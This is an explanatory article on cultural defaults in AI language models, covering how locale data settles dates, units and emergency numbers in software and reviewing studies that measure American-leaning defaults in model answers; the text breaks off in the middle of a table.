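# Cultural defaults in AI systems: calendars, units, names, holidays and customs

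## What a cultural default is and why a model must have one

People in different countries write dates in different orders, measure in different units, start the week on different days and keep different holidays. Each of these conventions is a local practice with workable alternatives. A language model has to follow some convention whenever it writes a date or a temperature, and users often do not say which one they want. The model's cultural default is the convention it follows when nothing in the prompt indicates which to use. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) reviews a good deal of research finding that models favour Western and especially American culture.

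*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) opens its study of cultural defaults with the question "What is the emergency phone number?" The number is 911 in the United States and Canada, 999 in Britain, 112 in India and 000 in Australia. The question is locale-ambiguous, meaning that it has no answer until somebody assumes a place. "When does the tax year end?" is another example. People rarely notice this assumption when they talk to each other, and someone asked on a Sydney street simply says "000". A model has no physical location to rely on, and a wrong assumption can do harm. The Australian Government's *Using other emergency numbers* warns the public not to dial 911, because those calls do not go through to 000.

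### How ordinary software settles the place

A phone or laptop avoids the problem by storing a locale, which is a language together with a place, such as French in Switzerland. Programs write the locale as a short tag, such as en-US for American English, en-GB for British English, or es-419 for the Spanish of Latin America as a whole. They use the tag to look up local conventions in CLDR, a large set of tables that the Unicode Consortium maintains alongside its better-known standard for encoding the world's scripts. (CLDR stood for "Common Locale Data Repository" until October 2026, when the Unicode Consortium's *CLDR 49 Release Note* (2026) changed the name to "Common Locale Data & Rules".) The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode CLDR Project* says that all modern operating systems and browsers include CLDR. When a phone shows a list of files, the date format, the units for file size and the alphabetical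 order usually come from CLDR.

The lookup treats language and region separately, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Locale Data Markup Language (LDML)* (2026). Patterns for writing amounts of money come from the language. The region determines the currency, the first day of the week, the 12-hour or 24-hour clock and the system of measurement. If a program has no table for the tag fr-US (French as used in the United States), it takes the layout from French and the currency from the region, and prints US dollars in the French format. Users can override single items by adding keys to the tag, for example to select a calendar (such as Thai Buddhist or one of several Islamic ones), a first weekday, or Celsius instead of Fahrenheit. A Briton who has moved to Texas can keep British English and switch all regional settings to American practice with one key. The Unicode Consortium also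 supplies patterns that arrange given name and surname to suit the locale.

Software has its own defaults for tags that give a language but no region. A program that follows the standard expands plain "en" to en-US before looking up regional items. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Default Content*, the default region is typically the one with the most speakers, such as the United States for English, Brazil for Portuguese and Germany for German. Arabic is an exception, with "World" as its region. Under the same guidance, translators should keep the base version of each language "as widely usable (neutral) as possible" while making sure that it works unchanged in the default region, which for English is the United States. Companies add their own fallbacks. When PayPal lacks the information to pick a language and region for a checkout page, it tries American English first.

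So an American default is older than chatbots. Unlike a chatbot's, these defaults are written down, and anyone can read, override or correct them. According to Ctrl.blog, most English locales inherited their data from American English until version 24 of CLDR introduced a "World" English for them to inherit from. A table edit in the October 2026 release moved Argentina, Chile, Paraguay, Uruguay and Zambia to the 24-hour clock.

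CLDR omits some local facts, such as drinking ages and tax years, and the Unicode Consortium removed international dialling codes in version 34 because such data changes too often. But a program that has the region code can look up these facts in other tables. For example, it can use the code AU to find Australia's emergency number.

### How a language model settles it

A language model has no region setting, so its assumptions about where the user is must come from the text it is given and from its training. A company that runs a chatbot can insert the user's country into the prompt, but the model receives this only as more text, which may or may not affect the answer.

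Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions. Developers then train it further on examples of requests with good replies, and on judgements of which replies are better. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind the public uses as an assistant. Neither stage installs a locale setting, but both can shift which country's answer the model gives when the question names no country, and not necessarily in the same way.

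A short formula separates the ingredients. Write q for the question, a for an answer and c for a place:

P(a | q) = Σ_c P(a | q, c) × P(c | q)

The left side is the probability that the model gives answer a. On the right, P(a | q, c) is the probability of that answer if the place is c, and P(c | q) is the weight the model in effect puts on c, given only the question. The sum runs over all places. Miao and colleagues use the same equation to describe how a model ought to answer, with c as the user's cultural background and q as the conversation so far.

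Suppose, with invented weights, that a model puts 0.5 on the United States, 0.2 on Britain, 0.2 on India and 0.1 on Australia, and that it has every country's emergency number right. Then P("911") = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.5. The answer a user sees depends on whether the model picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities or always gives the most likely one.

| User's country | Weight P(c \| q) | Local number | Chance of getting it if the model draws at random | Chance if it always gives the likeliest answer |
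|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5 | 911 | 50% | 100% |
| Britain | 0.2 | 999 | 20% | 0% |
| India | 0.2 | 112 | 20% | 0% |
| Australia | 0.1 | 000 | 10% | 0% |

Under the second rule, the model says "911" every time, so a moderate lean becomes a total default. Any lead has this effect, even with weights of 0.28 for the United States and 0.24 for each of the others. Deployed chatbots usually add some randomness, so they fall between the two columns, but researchers often switch the randomness off so that others can repeat their results, as Miao and colleagues did.

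The total default is also not clearly a mistake. If the model's users came from the four countries in these proportions, always saying "911" would be right for 50% of them, while drawing at random would be right for only 34% (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Training that rewards the largest number of correct answers would therefore push a model towards always saying "911", even though that is never the right answer for an Australian. The most likely answer also need not be the most useful. Callers can reach emergency services on 112 in Britain and India, and from mobile phones in Australia, so in this example "112" could help as many people as "911".

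A cue is anything in a conversation that hints at where the user is from, and it changes the weights. Suppose the message mentions a shop whose name is k times as likely to appear in a message from Australia as in one from any of the other three countries. Australia's weight relative to the others rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × k, so it exceeds the American weight of 0.5 only when k is greater than 5. For a similar cue pointing to Britain or India, k only has to exceed 2.5. Users from the countries with the lowest weights therefore have to give the strongest evidence before the model adapts, meaning that it switches from its default to the convention that fits them.

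The language of the question is the most obvious cue, but it is a weak one when many countries share that language. Mor-Lan and colleagues point out that French is an official language in 29 countries, from Switzerland to Haiti. They also describe a model that was asked the emergency-number question in Spanish and answered "911", which is correct in Mexico but wrong in Spain, where the number is 112.

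A model can sometimes avoid a default by asking which country the user means, and for a legal deadline it probably should. But it cannot ask about every date, unit and spelling in a reply, and a person in an emergency does not want a question back. Listing several countries' answers is more practical, but the model then has to pick the countries. In another example from Mor-Lan and colleagues, a model was asked in Korean about the international phone code and listed South Korea, the United States with Canada, and Japan. It still relied on a default to choose which countries to list alongside South Korea.

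The formula describes a model's answers, but it does not show that the model first works out a country and then looks up the convention. Some evidence suggests that models often don't follow these steps. In CAPRI, Miao and colleagues' test of units and other expressions, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a Chinese model from 2025, named the United States 94% of the time when it had to guess the user's country without any cues. Yet the models in that test mostly gave measurements in metric units by default. Asking a model where the user lives is therefore not enough to find the weights behind its answers, and the weights for temperatures may differ from those for prices.

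### Not knowing, not choosing, and getting it wrong

A user in Lyon shows a model a photo of a thermometer that reads 104 °F and asks for the temperature. The right reply is 40 °C. A model can get this wrong for largely unrelated reasons, and each needs a different fix.

A model may lack information about a country's conventions. This is unlikely for France's use of Celsius but quite possible for a small country's tax year. Such a model fails even when the user names the country, so it needs better information.

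A model may have the relevant knowledge but not select it. For example, it may answer in Celsius when told that the user is French, but in Fahrenheit when it has to work that out. Mor-Lan and colleagues distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can answer, from its propensity, which is what it assumes when nobody specifies. They argue that a fact the model holds but does not select is "effectively erased" for the user who needed it. Selection can fail because the model doesn't infer the user's country, or because it infers the country correctly but doesn't use it. Miao and colleagues designed CAPRI to tell these two failures apart.

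Or the model may choose Celsius but convert the temperature incorrectly. Converting from Fahrenheit means subtracting 32 and multiplying by 5/9. A model that skips the subtraction reports about 58 °C, which is in the right unit but far too high. This error calls for a calculator rather than more data about France.

In terms of the formula, a selection failure means that the weight P(c | q) is wrong or that the model does not use what it has inferred, while missing knowledge and faulty execution both distort P(a | q, c). Naming the country in the prompt therefore isolates selection but does not separate the other two. To separate them, a tester has to ask about the convention on its own ("Which temperature scale do people use in France?") and then check the arithmetic. Few tests do all of this. CAPRI scores only the unit, so "58 °C" would count as correct. That is reasonable for a test of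 selection, but a high score does not mean that users got the right number.

### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

In these examples c is a country, as it is in most of the research. This makes sense for units, currencies and emergency numbers because governments and standards bodies set them nationally, so a tester can mark an answer right or wrong. Miao and colleagues chose units partly for this reason, and also because a mistaken guess about someone's currency is less likely to stereotype them than a guess about their values. Countries are also convenient because researchers can recruit people and look up rules by country.

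Treating a country as a stand-in for a culture hides variation within the country. Britain mixes metric and imperial measures so thoroughly that Miao and colleagues left it out of their questions on distance and room size, and the minimum wage in the United States depends on the state. Conventions also vary by region, religion and language, and someone who grew up between two cultures may follow either one's conventions, depending on the occasion. It is also unclear who can speak for a country. To check the CAPRI conversations, its makers recruited people for each of ten countries who had lived there for at least five of the previous fifteen years, but most now live in the United States or Britain.

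Ordinary software can make finer distinctions than country. The Unicode Consortium provides tags for English as used in Scotland or California, and for Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. A person's country is a good guide to their currency or emergency number, but a much weaker guide to what they eat at a wedding or how they address an older relative. On such customs, a model can match the national pattern and still be wrong about the person it is answering.

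## Measuring defaults with questions that name no country

To find a model's default, a researcher can ask a question whose answer depends on the country, without naming one, and check which country the answer fits. Matching answers to countries is difficult. "The Fourth of July" indicates the United States, but "Christmas" fits dozens of countries, and a reply that lists five countries doesn't indicate a single default.

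### Early tests

People who built question-answering tests used to discard questions whose answers depend on an unnamed place. Zhang and Choi explain in *SituatedQA* (2021) that annotators often could not agree on which place to assume. They built their own set of these questions by deleting place names from existing ones. One example is "When was the last time states were created?", which has the answer 1959 for the United States and 1996 for Nigeria. They then ran two question-answering systems without naming a place, so each correct answer showed which place the system had assumed. A system that looked up passages in Wikipedia was right in 23.8% of the cases where the intended place was the United States, 10% of those for India and 2.9% of those for rarely mentioned places. Zhang and Choi concluded that the systems leaned heavily towards the United States and India, though the Indian figure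 rests on two correct answers out of 20.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, tried a similar approach on chatbots. They asked ChatGPT in 11 languages to list ten public holidays, and did the same for seven other categories, including songs, films and mountains. They looked up each item on Wikipedia and gave it a point if it belonged to the culture of the language they had asked in. New Year's Day earned a point in every language, but Thanksgiving only in English. ChatGPT averaged 7.3 points out of ten in English and 1.4 in the other languages. Its Chinese list of holidays included Thanksgiving, St Patrick's Day, Halloween and US Independence Day. Its Arabic list included the two Eids, but also Thanksgiving and US Independence Day. Newer models did worse outside English. The earlier OpenAI model text-davinci-003 averaged 3.1, ChatGPT 1.4 and GPT-4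 1.2.

These scores are hard to interpret because the request was open-ended. ChatGPT's English list included Diwali, Bastille Day and the Lunar New Year, which suggests that it was answering a question about holidays around the world. On that reading, Thanksgiving is not a mistake in a list written in Chinese, but a list that includes April Fools' Day and omits China's National Day is hard to defend on any reading. Wang and colleagues also did not estimate how many points a neutral list would earn. They did show that a high score in Chinese was possible, since Ernie, a model trained on both Chinese and English text, scored 7.6 in Chinese, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4. But their method treats each language as one culture, so it cannot distinguish France from Haiti.

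### How LocQA counts American answers

LocQA, the test that Mor-Lan and colleagues built, uses factual questions and takes coincidence into account. Its 44 questions, in 12 languages, cover subjects such as electric plugs, parental leave, the shape of a stop sign and the first minister of defence. Annotators recorded the correct answers for countries with at least a million native speakers of the language. This gave 49 locales, of which 20 are Spanish-speaking, while Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. The test therefore has 2,156 recorded answers (44 × 49) but only 528 different prompts (44 × 12). Translators had to keep the questions ambiguous. In the Hebrew question about parliament, for example, they used a general word because "Knesset" would have revealed that the question was about Israel.

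The researchers put the questions to 32 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with no other instructions. Their measure of global bias is a subtraction:

Global bias = share of replies that include the US answer − share expected from coincidence

The expected share for a language is the fraction of its locales that have the same answer as the United States, averaged over the questions. The overall expected share is the average of these values across the 11 languages other than English.

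One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, answered 17 September 1787, the date of the American constitution. None of LocQA's seven French-speaking locales has a constitution of that date, so the expected share is 0 and the reply counts as 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum.

A model asked in Indonesian for the legal drinking age might answer "21", which is the American age but also the correct one for Indonesia. The test has one other locale for this language, Malaysia. If Malaysia's recorded answer is also 21, the expected share is 1 and the reply counts as 0. If Malaysia's were 18, the expected share would be 0.5 and the reply would count as 0.5, even though it is still correct for Indonesia.

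On average, models included the US answer in 50% of their replies to non-English questions. The expected rate was 26%, which gives a global bias of 0.24. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, to 0.42 for xAI's Grok 4.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also sorted the replies by the way in which America came in:

| Type | What the model does | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
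| Intrusion | Gives a correct local answer and adds the US one | 17.5% |
| Selection | Picks an answer that fits the US and some of the language's countries, but not others | 8.7% |
| Erasure | Gives the US answer in place of any local one | 6.5% |
| Framing | Explains the local answer by contrast with the US | 1.4% |

Most of the remaining US answers were coincidences, like the Indonesian drinking age. The French reply about the constitution is an erasure, and the reply "911" to a Spanish question is a selection. About half of the replies in the table are intrusions, so a typical American default in this test adds an unneeded line rather than giving a wrong answer.

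### Large and small countries that share a language

Global bias does not show whether a model answering in Spanish has Mexico or Honduras in mind. For this, Mor-Lan and colleagues calculate a regional bias for each country:

Regional bias = country's share of the matches in the model's replies ÷ its expected share

A value above 1 means that the model over-represents the country, and a value below 1 that it under-represents it.

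LocQA's German-speaking locales are Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and one question asks for the national currency. Germany and Austria share the euro. In the expected counts, an answer that two countries share adds 2 to the count of each, so the counts are 2, 2 and 1, and the expected shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. A model that answers "the euro" matches Germany and Austria once each and Switzerland not at all. The observed shares are 50%, 50% and 0%, which gives Germany and Austria a regional bias of 1.25 and Switzerland 0. (The full calculation adds up the counts for all the questions in a language before dividing.)

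In Spanish, the models over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In English they favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia, and in French they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Mor-Lan and colleagues call models "demographic probability engines" because regional bias rises with the number of speakers (a correlation of 0.64). But a country with ten times as many speakers scores only 0.19 higher, so the fitted line puts Mexico about 0.3 above Uruguay, which has roughly a fortieth of Mexico's population. The fit also explains only 41% of the variation between countries. Congo is under-represented despite having tens of millions of French speakers, so population may partly be a proxy for something else, such as how much has been written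 about a country.

The two biases also differ by topic. The last column below gives the average distance of regional bias from 1.

| Topic | US answer observed | US answer expected | Global bias | Size of regional bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 41% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Language | 69% | 46% | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Holidays and calendar | 67% | 47% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Leisure and culture | 38% | 31% | 0.07 | 0.69 |
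| Law | 59% | 54% | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The leisure and culture category has the least balanced treatment of countries within a language, but it has only three questions, and one is about whether the national football team has ever won the World Cup. A Spanish reply that names Argentina, Uruguay and Spain favours countries that are good at football, whatever their size. The law category also has only three questions, so its low global bias could change if the questions covered different laws.

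### Which baseline is fair

Both of LocQA's expected shares describe a model that picks one of the language's countries at random for each question and gives that country's answer. This is an odd ideal for an assistant, and other sensible ways of answering get strange scores. The table shows the global bias a model would have if it behaved the same way on every question, calculated with the average expected share of 26%.

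| Behaviour on every question | Replies with the US answer | Global bias |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which country the user means | 0% | −0.26 |
| Answers for one of the language's countries at random | 26% | 0 |
| Gives the right local answer and adds the US one | 100% | 0.74 |
| Gives only the US answer | 100% | 0.74 |

The last two models get the same score, although one helps local users and the other misleads them. The problem is worse in Spanish because the United States is one of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales. A reply that listed the correct answer for all 20 would always include the American one and so get the highest possible bias score. The regional bias measure has a similar flaw. If a model answers the German question with "the euro, or the franc in Switzerland", its reply is correct for all three countries, but their observed shares are a third each, so Switzerland scores 1.67 and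 appears over-represented.

If intrusions did not count, the share of replies including the US answer would fall from 50% to 32.5%, and the average global bias would fall from 0.24 to about 0.07. That would be too lenient, because someone who asks in Korean about a dialling code has no obvious need for the American one. The important question is whether models add the United States more readily than other foreign countries, which a tester could check by counting Japanese or German answers in the same way. LocQA cannot do this because its scoring procedure counts only local and American answers. When a model listed the codes for South Korea, the United States and Japan, the Japanese code did not affect the score.

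The regional baseline gives Uruguay the same weight as Mexico, which is reasonable if the aim is for every country to have an equal chance of appearing. But if a model's Spanish-speaking users are spread across countries in proportion to population, equal weights would give most of them the wrong answer more often than weighting by population would. The slow rise in regional bias suggests that models favour large countries much less than their numbers of speakers would justify. The same results can therefore show a bias against small countries or towards them, depending on the baseline.

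Models that rarely commit to an answer also look less biased. LocQA's scoring detected neither a local answer nor the American one in 18.2% of replies, a share that ranged from 5% to 51% between models. Global bias correlated at 0.80 with how often a model gave a recognisable answer. When Mor-Lan and colleagues recalculated the scores without the unrecognised replies, the new ranking of models correlated at 0.81 with the old one. That supports the broad order, but a score near 0, like Falcon 3's, could still come from vagueness as well as from balance.

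### What changes when the prompt names the country

A default matters less if the user can override it in a few words. Mor-Lan and colleagues tested this by adding the place to each question, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" They then measured the share of each model's remaining errors that were American answers. This share tended to be higher in more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those with over 70% accuracy. They conclude that making models larger and better will not by itself remove the American default.

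The result is easy to overinterpret because it describes the share of errors that are American answers. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and gives the American answer in 6 of its 30 errors, while a better model answers 95 correctly and gives the American answer in 2 of its 5 errors. The American share doubles from 20% to 40%, but the number of mistaken American answers falls from 6 to 2.

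Newer models adapt very well to a stated country. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku and Qwen 3.5 questions in English that depend on location, such as a request for reliable mobile carriers. The models' answers fitted the user's country about 10% of the time without any information about the user, and 99.7% of the time when the prompt stated the country. This suggests that the models knew suitable answers but didn't select them without being told the country, although the test checked only whether an answer suited the country, not whether every fact in it was right. The 10% also depends on the test's mix of users. For example, a model that always assumed America would score 10% if a tenth of the users were American, and 50% if half of them were. Okite and colleagues found that most of the answers without context assumed a Western setting.

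### When the language of the question picks the country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, recorded which country's institutions an answer mainly described, rather than counting mentions of the United States. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese. They sent these to four American and three Chinese models, first with no further instructions, then with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and finally with an instruction to give a single answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 replies. The table leaves out the "helpful" condition, which made little difference to how often models settled on one country.

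| Instruction | Models | Prompt language | US | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | English | 29% | 0% | 1% | 35% | 35% |
| None | American | Chinese | 1% | 43% | 0% | 8% | 49% |
| None | Chinese | English | 16% | 8% | 2% | 61% | 13% |
| None | Chinese | Chinese | 1% | 62% | 1% | 19% | 18% |
| Single answer | American | English | 70% | 1% | 21% | 1% | 8% |
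| Single answer | American | Chinese | 0% | 59% | 1% | 1% | 40% |
| Single answer | Chinese | English | 81% | 1% | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| Single answer | Chinese | Chinese | 6% | 46% | 1% | 0% | 47% |

The language of the prompt affected the answers more than where the developer was based. When they had to give one answer, the seven models together described American rules in 74.5% of their replies to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their replies to Chinese prompts. In English, the Chinese models chose American rules more often than the American models did. A Chinese speaker living in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese may therefore get an explanation of the Chinese rules, which do not apply to them.

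LocQA and the study by Wang and Suresh count different things, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. In LocQA, American answers turned up in all the other languages, while in Wang and Suresh's study, American rules almost never dominated a reply to a Chinese prompt. A reply that explains Chinese rules and mentions the American equivalent would be an intrusion in LocQA, but Wang and Suresh would classify it under China or under several countries, depending on its emphasis. LocQA also found that models seldom replaced the local answer altogether. Together, the results suggest that models usually answer for a country where people speak the question's language, and often add American information.

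The comparison between the two languages is slightly uneven. The sample Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which suggest mainland China or Singapore rather than Taiwan or Hong Kong, but nothing in the English prompts distinguishes Britain from America. Wang and Suresh also warn that companies may add hidden instructions to the models they offer online, so the study describes the products' behavior but does not isolate the effect of language.

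Telling the models to give one answer changed the results so much that describing a model's default without saying how the tester asked is misleading. The American models settled on a single country in 37% of replies with no instructions, and in 76% when told to give one answer. Multiple-choice tests force a choice in the same way. In one such test, reported in *DiSCo* (Arora and Saraogi, 2026), British and American options made up about 35% of selections among 12 cultures. Forcing a choice is a good way to expose a hidden bias, but it exaggerates how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

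Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the location, or at least say at the start which country its answer covers. Neither their labels nor LocQA's score distinguishes an answer that states its assumption from one that never mentions it. An answer such as "In the United States, the rule is as follows; tell me if you live elsewhere" counts as an American default in both.

### Who reads the answers

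LocQA's scores depend on another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which extracted the answers from every reply. The researchers checked 80 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 92% of them. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 97%, and the sample averages fewer than seven judgements for each of the 12 languages. They also repeated the scoring with GPT-5-mini, and the two sets of global bias scores had a correlation of 0.99. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be specific to one judge, but both judges could make the same mistakes, and the correlation could be high even if one consistently found more American answers.

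Other research gives reason to be cautious about model judges. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five of them in 25 languages and found that their verdicts were often inconsistent across languages. Agreement averaged about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was particularly low in languages with little training text. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of 33 papers on multilingual and less widely written languages, reports that researchers tend to trust such judges too much and often rely on just one. LocQA is less exposed to these problems than most, because its languages are widely written and its judge only has to spot known answers such as "911", which is much easier than deciding whether an essay is good.

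Answers are harder to judge when there is no list of correct ones. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contextualized Evaluations* that nobody can properly rate an answer to an underspecified question without knowing who asked it. They therefore gave their evaluators an invented user and asked how well the answer suited that person. On this test, a model judge rated GPT-4o's default answers as a better fit for people from Western cultures. Human ratings of cultural fit on 25 questions correlated with the judge's at only 0.53. Malaviya and colleagues present the finding as a possible bias that needs stronger evidence.

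Wang and Suresh avoided model judges because a model with an American default of its own might fail to detect one in the replies. Human labels are not fully reliable either, since a second annotator who relabelled 150 of the replies agreed with the first on 83% of them.

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on English questions that people had actually typed into chatbots. About 9% of answers assumed an American setting without any sign that the user wanted one. This is far below LocQA's 50%, mainly because many everyday questions, such as which foods are high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere. The overall rate was higher with web search (13.1%) than without it (9.1%), although Gemini improved.

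The judge in this study, GPT-5.4-mini, was right in 87% of the cases where it reported a failure of any kind, and it caught 75% of the failures that human readers had found. If those rates hold for American assumptions, the true figure is nearer 11% than 9% (9.3 × 0.87 ÷ 0.75). Agreement between the two readers who supplied the human labels was 0.58 before they discussed their differences and 0.79 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

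## Units of measurement and currency

Units are the easiest convention to test. They are standardized within each country, and a simple text search can find "°F" in a reply. Lengths and weights also convert exactly. In July 1959 the US National Bureau of Standards adopted exact equivalents of 0.9144 metres for the yard and 0.45359237 kilograms for the pound. "5 miles" and "8.05 km" therefore describe the same distance after rounding, and a model that picks the wrong unit still gives the correct distance. Currency exchange rates change, however, so a converted price is correct only for a particular date.

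Some countries use more than one system of units, and Britain is the best-known example. According to the UK government's *Choice on units of measurement* (2023), traders must use metric units with a few exceptions, such as pints for draught beer, while people commonly measure their walks in miles and their height in feet and inches. In CAPRI, the test by Miao and colleagues, the expected units for British users are therefore miles per hour for speed and Celsius for temperature. Older units also remain in use in places that are officially metric. Some of the people who checked CAPRI's conversations gave room sizes in the Korean pyeong or the Japanese jō, but none of the models did.

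### Which unit a model falls back on

Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, tested seven open 2024 models from the Llama, Qwen and Aya families. They asked in English for GDP per head, food prices and distances between cities, at first without specifying a unit.

| Question | Most common unit | Share of answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per head, 148 countries | US dollars | 80% | Local currency 17%, other currencies 3% |
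| Food prices outside the US | Kilograms | 100% | None |
| Food prices in the US | Pounds | 100% | None |
| Distances in Germany, Russia, China and Japan | Kilometres | 100% | None |
| Distances in the US | Miles | 73% | Kilometres 27% |

These defaults mostly depend on the place in the question, regardless of who is asking. A German who asks how far Chicago is from Detroit will usually get an answer in miles. That is defensible if they plan to drive there and will be reading American road signs, but less so if they only want a sense of the distance. Only the dollar answers apply an American convention to other countries, and even that is ordinary practice, since economists usually publish GDP in dollars.

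### What a change of unit does to accuracy

Bui and colleagues then named a unit in each question and told the models to reply with a number and no explanation. They scored the replies by how far they were from the true figure:

Score = 100 × (1 − average error), where any error above 100% counts as 100%

A score of 57 means the answers were off by 43% on average. Across the seven models and five sets of questions, the default unit gave the best score in 28 of 35 cases. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on food prices per kilogram but 29 on the same prices per pound. Its score fell only from 75 to 71 when it gave Asian and European distances in miles, and on American food prices it did slightly better in kilograms (75) than in pounds (73).

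Suppose rice costs 1,000 naira a kilogram in Nigeria and a user asks for the price per pound. Bui and colleagues break such a question into three steps. The model has to recall the price in the usual unit (1,000 naira per kilogram), recall how the units are related (a pound is 0.4536 kg) and do the arithmetic (1,000 × 0.4536 ≈ 454 naira). A mistake in the first step causes the same percentage error in any unit, so a model that recalls 900 naira will give a price that is 10% too low, whether per kilogram or per pound. The other two steps can introduce further errors.

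| Answer per pound | What the model did | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 naira | Converted correctly | 0% | 100 |
| 1,000 naira | Repeated the price per kilogram | 120% | 0 |
| 2,205 naira | Divided by 0.4536 instead of multiplying | 386% | 0 |

The second row probably matters most for interpreting the results, because the penalty for ignoring the unit depends on its size. Llama 3.3 scored 46 with the peittha, a Burmese weight of about 1.63 kg, and only 29 with the far more familiar pound. This gap probably comes from the scoring rather than from better knowledge of the peittha. A model that gives the price per kilogram as the price per peittha is only 39% too low and scores 61, while the same mistake with a pound scores 0. Comparisons between units in this study therefore need some caution, though the general drop in scores away from the default is too large and too common to be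 a product of the scoring.

With currencies, the second step is the hard one. Conversions between units of weight are fixed, but exchange rates change, so a model that has to give a country's 2021 GDP in Vietnamese dong needs that year's rate of about 23,000 dong to the dollar. The seven models' average score was 63 in dollars, 53 in euros, 47 in British pounds, and about 1 in Uzbek som and Sudanese pounds. The largest models averaged 43 with the currencies of high-income countries, which Bui and colleagues describe as 34% better than with those of low-income countries (apparently meaning 34 points on this scale). A model could do badly with a poor country's currency because its training text seldom mentions the exchange rate, or because the rate changed so much that the text contains several conflicting ones. It is unclear from the scores which explanation applies.

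Matching the language to the unit did not solve the problem. When Bui and colleagues asked in Korean, Llama 3.3 scored 38 points lower on questions in won than on questions in dollars. In Turkish, it scored 57 points lower in lira than in dollars.

### Letting the model show its working

Much of the loss disappeared when large models could work through the steps. Bui and colleagues either asked for the figure, the exchange rate and the conversion in separate prompts, or told the model to explain before it answered. For currencies, models with at least 70 billion parameters scored 72% lower than they did in dollars when they had to answer at once, but less than 1% lower when the researchers split the question up. These models evidently had both the GDP figure and the exchange rate but could not combine them in a single step. Smaller models still scored 31% lower with separate prompts, so they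 lacked some of the facts or made mistakes in the arithmetic.

The explanations cost money because companies charge for each fragment of text a model produces. At one provider's prices for Llama 3.3 70B, explained answers cost about four times as much as bare numbers for other currencies, and about three times as much for other units of weight and length. Bui and colleagues argue that this burden falls on users whose units are not the default, many of them in poor countries. They have a point, since the models started from dollars in 91% of their explanations about currency, and converting is extra work. But the figures overstate the penalty, because an explained answer in dollars would also cost more than a bare number, and a calculator or a table of exchange rates would do the conversion more cheaply than a paragraph of reasoning.

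*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) suggests why answering at once is difficult for models. It tested small and medium-sized open models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. A person would convert both lengths to centimetres, but the models' choices fitted a cruder method that weighs the difference in numbers (110 is bigger than 1.2) against the difference in units (a metre is bigger than a centimetre). This method usually gives the right answer when the lengths are far apart and fails when they are close. For one model, it accounted for 82% of the variation in preferences on metric lengths, compared with 69% for the true difference in length. The models also tended to be less accurate when comparing metric with imperial units than when comparing units within one system.

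Newer models convert well when the problem contains all the facts. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026), five small open systems solved word problems rewritten with different metric units, such as 200 cm instead of 2 m. The change made almost no difference to three versions of Qwen3.5, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell only from 99.7% to 97.1%. But Mistral Small 4 fell from 98.0% to 69.9%, and in the whole test it gave 265 answers that were wrong by an exact power of ten, such as ten or a hundred times too large. *NUMCoT* (2024) had already found that most errors with units came from getting their relative sizes wrong, and that step-by-step reasoning made such errors much rarer. But metric conversions only move the decimal point, so Atta-Duncan's results do not show how these models would handle pounds or Sudanese currency.

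### Working out the unit from hints about the user

The prompts in the tests above named the unit or left the choice open, and gave no hints about the user. Miao and colleagues added such hints in CAPRI, a set of 4,992 short English conversations, each with an image. Of these, 3,672 end with a question about a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, and the rest ask about the time of day or an amount. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write conversations with gaps and then fill the gaps with details from ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

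In one conversation, a customer asks for help with a thermometer marked in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. The French customer is called Antoine and has the phone number 06 12 34 56 78, while the American is called James and has the number (302) 555-0182. Both end by asking, "What is the temperature of the thermometer?" Each conversation comes in six versions. In a separate task, the models had to identify the user's country.

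| Version | What the model sees | How often models name the right country |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | The image and the final question | Almost never |
| Neutral | A conversation with the local details removed | Almost never |
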